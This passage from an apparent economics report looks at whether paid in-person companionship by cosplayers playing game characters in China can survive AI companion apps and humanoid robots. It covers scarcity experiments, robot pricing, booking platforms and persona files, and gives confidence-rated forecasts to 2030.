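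Imas also expects people to keep wanting things that others cannot have. Fortune (2026) reports that in one of his experiments, people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would be unable to buy it. In another experiment, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. However, Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the AI prints gained no value from being the only copy, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

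These bidders paid real money, unlike the volunteers in experiments on AI empathy, and the results fit Lin An's purchase of exclusive rights to a cosplayer's performance. But the results may not apply to companionship, because the bidders were bidding on prints and because a chatbot can seem exclusive to each of its users.

Adam Ozimek, another economist, gives an example from the art market in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. The owner of a supposed Picasso that had sold for US$2 million was unhappy when it turned out to be a perfect visual copy. Buyers can care who made a thing even when a copy looks the same. Gu might similarly object if her performer turned out to be a machine, though she already knows that the Charlie on her phone is one.

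In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Philip Trammell doubts that such preferences will keep much of the world's income flowing to workers. Human company takes time, and choosing it means giving up more as the alternatives improve. People already spend more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more. Commissions and companion apps could follow the same pattern, with commissions priced higher but most of the money going to the apps.

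Trammell also argues that inventors keep finding new things to sell. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, people would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people bought new goods such as cars and smartphones, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy, and its wages come to less than 0.6%.

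Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison because nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality are also relational, and together employ nearly 50 million Americans. This defends his general argument well but offers little reassurance about cosplayers' prospects, because their work is much closer to a singer's than to a nurse's. He also accepts that workers' share of total income may fall, and he told Patel that economists have no data on how much customers would pay to keep a human involved.

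Trammell also raises the possibility that a few top entertainers will take most of what people still spend on human work. Commissions are partly protected from this because even the most popular cosplayer can spend the day with only one client. Fans who can't book her have to choose someone else or wait.

### Robots and headsets

Arguments that a job is safe because machines lack some ability have often been wrong. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that economists once thought machines could do only routine tasks, a distinction that no longer holds. The argument that paid human companionship is safe because software can't hold your hand may also prove wrong.

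Chi Cheng is saving for a humanoid robot that looks like Xavier. Companies have begun to sell life-sized companion robots, though not ones that look like him. In June 2026, the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, which has silicone skin and costs from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (about US$17,000 to US$140,000). The male version is 183 centimetres tall. The robot has 88 motorised joints and runs its emotional AI on its own processor, according to The News International's *UBTech launches U1 humanoid robots for emotional companionship in China* (2026). It also has microphones, cameras in its eyes and sensors in its chest, according to AFP's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026), so an owner would have to share much more with it than her chat history.

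The American company Realbotix began taking orders in November 2026 for four cheaper models priced under US$12,000. Thompson (2026), in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, describes them as essentially armless torsos. Customers will need a subscription to interact with them, and a limited number will ship in 2027, according to MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026). Without arms, a companion can't do the one thing that Gao and colleagues found some otome players missed.

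The cheapest U1 costs as much as 166 of Gu's commissions, enough to hire a student three times a year for 55 years. But a robot can be used every day. If its owner spent three hours a day with it for five years, it would cost about 22 yuan an hour before repairs, roughly a quarter of what Gu pays, though most students couldn't afford the purchase price.

Renting out robots would avoid that obstacle. A business that charged 300 yuan a day, the low end of what cosplayers usually charge, would recover the price of the cheapest U1 after 400 bookings, not counting staff, cleaning and transport costs. The male model weighs 42 kilograms, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’* (2026), so someone would have to deliver it. The robot would also have to stay in character through a crowded mall, a meal and a cake-decorating class, and nobody appears to have shown a U1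 doing anything like that.

Headsets cost less but threaten a smaller part of the trade. A headset can make a life-sized Xavier seem to sit across a real table, which might satisfy a player who mainly wants to see him, but he can't take her hand or tie her shoelaces. Most players who would be content with a headset would probably never have hired a cosplayer.

### Platforms, persona files and licensed likenesses

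Better organisation could help human performers as much as robots could harm them. A companion app could provide the kind of booking platform that some performers in Taiyuan want. The app already has a record of which character a user loves and how he talks to her, so it could also find a suitable performer to play her.

The app would have a strong financial reason to do this. A 20% cut of a 700-yuan fee is 140 yuan, more than three times what the average paying user of Xingye and Talkie spent in nine months. But the app would also take on new risks, including harassment, clients who lie about their age, and violating Chinese rules against encouraging dependence, so the company might prefer to leave these arrangements to strangers on Xianyu.

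The app could also give the performer a persona file, a short summary of the character's manner and his history with the client, like the one Yezi made to revive her lost companion Jianwen. A performer could read a few thousand characters of text in 15 minutes. The client should be able to remove anything private before the app sends the file.

If a game studio licensed cosplayers to play its characters, the licence would remove their current copyright risk. But the studio would probably want a share of the fee and control over what the character may do, and some hobbyists would then stop.

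Real people can also license their likenesses. IBTimes UK reports a price of US$9.99 for Lily Phillips's AI twin. If 10,000 fans each paid that once, they would spend almost US$100,000. A star's limited time protects less famous performers, because she can't serve every fan herself, and an AI twin removes that protection. The twin could also make time with the real star more valuable, but only she can sell that time.

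An OnlyFans investor quoted by Tubefilter said that in a world full of AI content, "the scarce asset is human connection". The investor profits if that is true, but customers have given the idea a little support. According to 404 Media, subscribers who sued over hired chatters said they would consider spending money on the site again if it stopped performers from using agencies to talk to fans. Statements made in a lawsuit may not predict what people will buy, but OnlyFans could easily test this one by offering a guaranteed human reply at a higher price.

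### Forecasts

The percentages below are rough judgements.

| Forecast | Confidence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in China spend less on human text partners in 2028 than in 2026 | 85% | Order data that show equal or higher spending |
| In every year to 2030, fewer than 2% of regular AI companion users in China hire someone to play their companion | 90% | A representative survey that finds 2% or more in any year |
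| By the end of 2029, a company in East Asia sells dates with performers who prepare from the client's AI chats | 65% | No such service on sale by then |
| People in China sell fewer hours of company in 2030 than in 2026, counting text and in-person work together | 75% | Surveys of workers that show equal or more hours |
| In 2029, humans still perform most paid in-person dates with game characters in China | 85% | Robots account for at least half of bookings |

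The forecast about robots is the one that unexpected progress could most easily overturn. AI is improving very quickly, and once a robot could manage a day out with a customer, rental shops could adopt it fast. The 85% estimate is based on the time it would take to make such robots cheap, safe in crowds and convincing as a particular character.

New laws could upset several forecasts at once. If China banned virtual partners for adults as well as minors, some users might return to human chat partners, and spending on them could rise without any change in the technology. Nobody now publishes the data needed to test the forecasts about text partners and total hours, so those forecasts may remain untested unless a platform or university starts collecting it.

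### How far these markets can stand for others

Most of the evidence that AI replaces human chat partners, or writes their messages for them, comes from services for English-speaking customers, so this trend does not depend on anything peculiar to East Asia. But people's willingness to hire someone to embody a character has been documented almost entirely among young Chinese women, and there are several reasons to expect such hiring to be less common elsewhere.

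China has many hobbyist cosplayers who own the wigs, know the stories and will work for little money. It also has games in which millions of women have fallen for the same few male characters, so a cosplayer who can play one of them, such as Xavier, can serve many clients. A user who has invented her own AI companion would need a performer to learn the character from scratch.

Most users of AI companion platforms worldwide are men, and sexual content is a large part of what many of them buy. A man who wanted to meet his AI girlfriend in person would often be asking for something close to sex work, which has different laws, prices and dangers. Few women would spend a day alone with him for 700 yuan. Japan's rental girlfriends show that a trade with male clients can work under strict rules about touch and meeting in public places, but those rules might exclude what the user of an AI girlfriend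 most wants.

Some of the pressures behind Chinese demand are also unusually strong. Zhang and Lu note that women who do not marry face social pressure and rejection by their families. A paid date with no consequences is worth more to them than to women whose families do not mind if they stay single.

Other motives are not specific to China. Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu, told Fu (2026) that she turned to AI when she moved there for her first job and had no friends her own age. Young people everywhere move to unfamiliar cities. Cosplayers in Auckland and Hong Kong have also found clients, so the trade can extend beyond mainland China, though the Auckland client found the cosplayer who played Xavier for her on a Chinese app.

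Age may limit the comparison more than nationality does. Students have free summers, little money and friends who understand why someone would hire a cosplayer. Older people who live alone might also pay for human company, but they would be more likely to want a regular visitor than someone playing a game character. Weekly phone calls may be a better model for that market than a cosplayer's visits three times a year.
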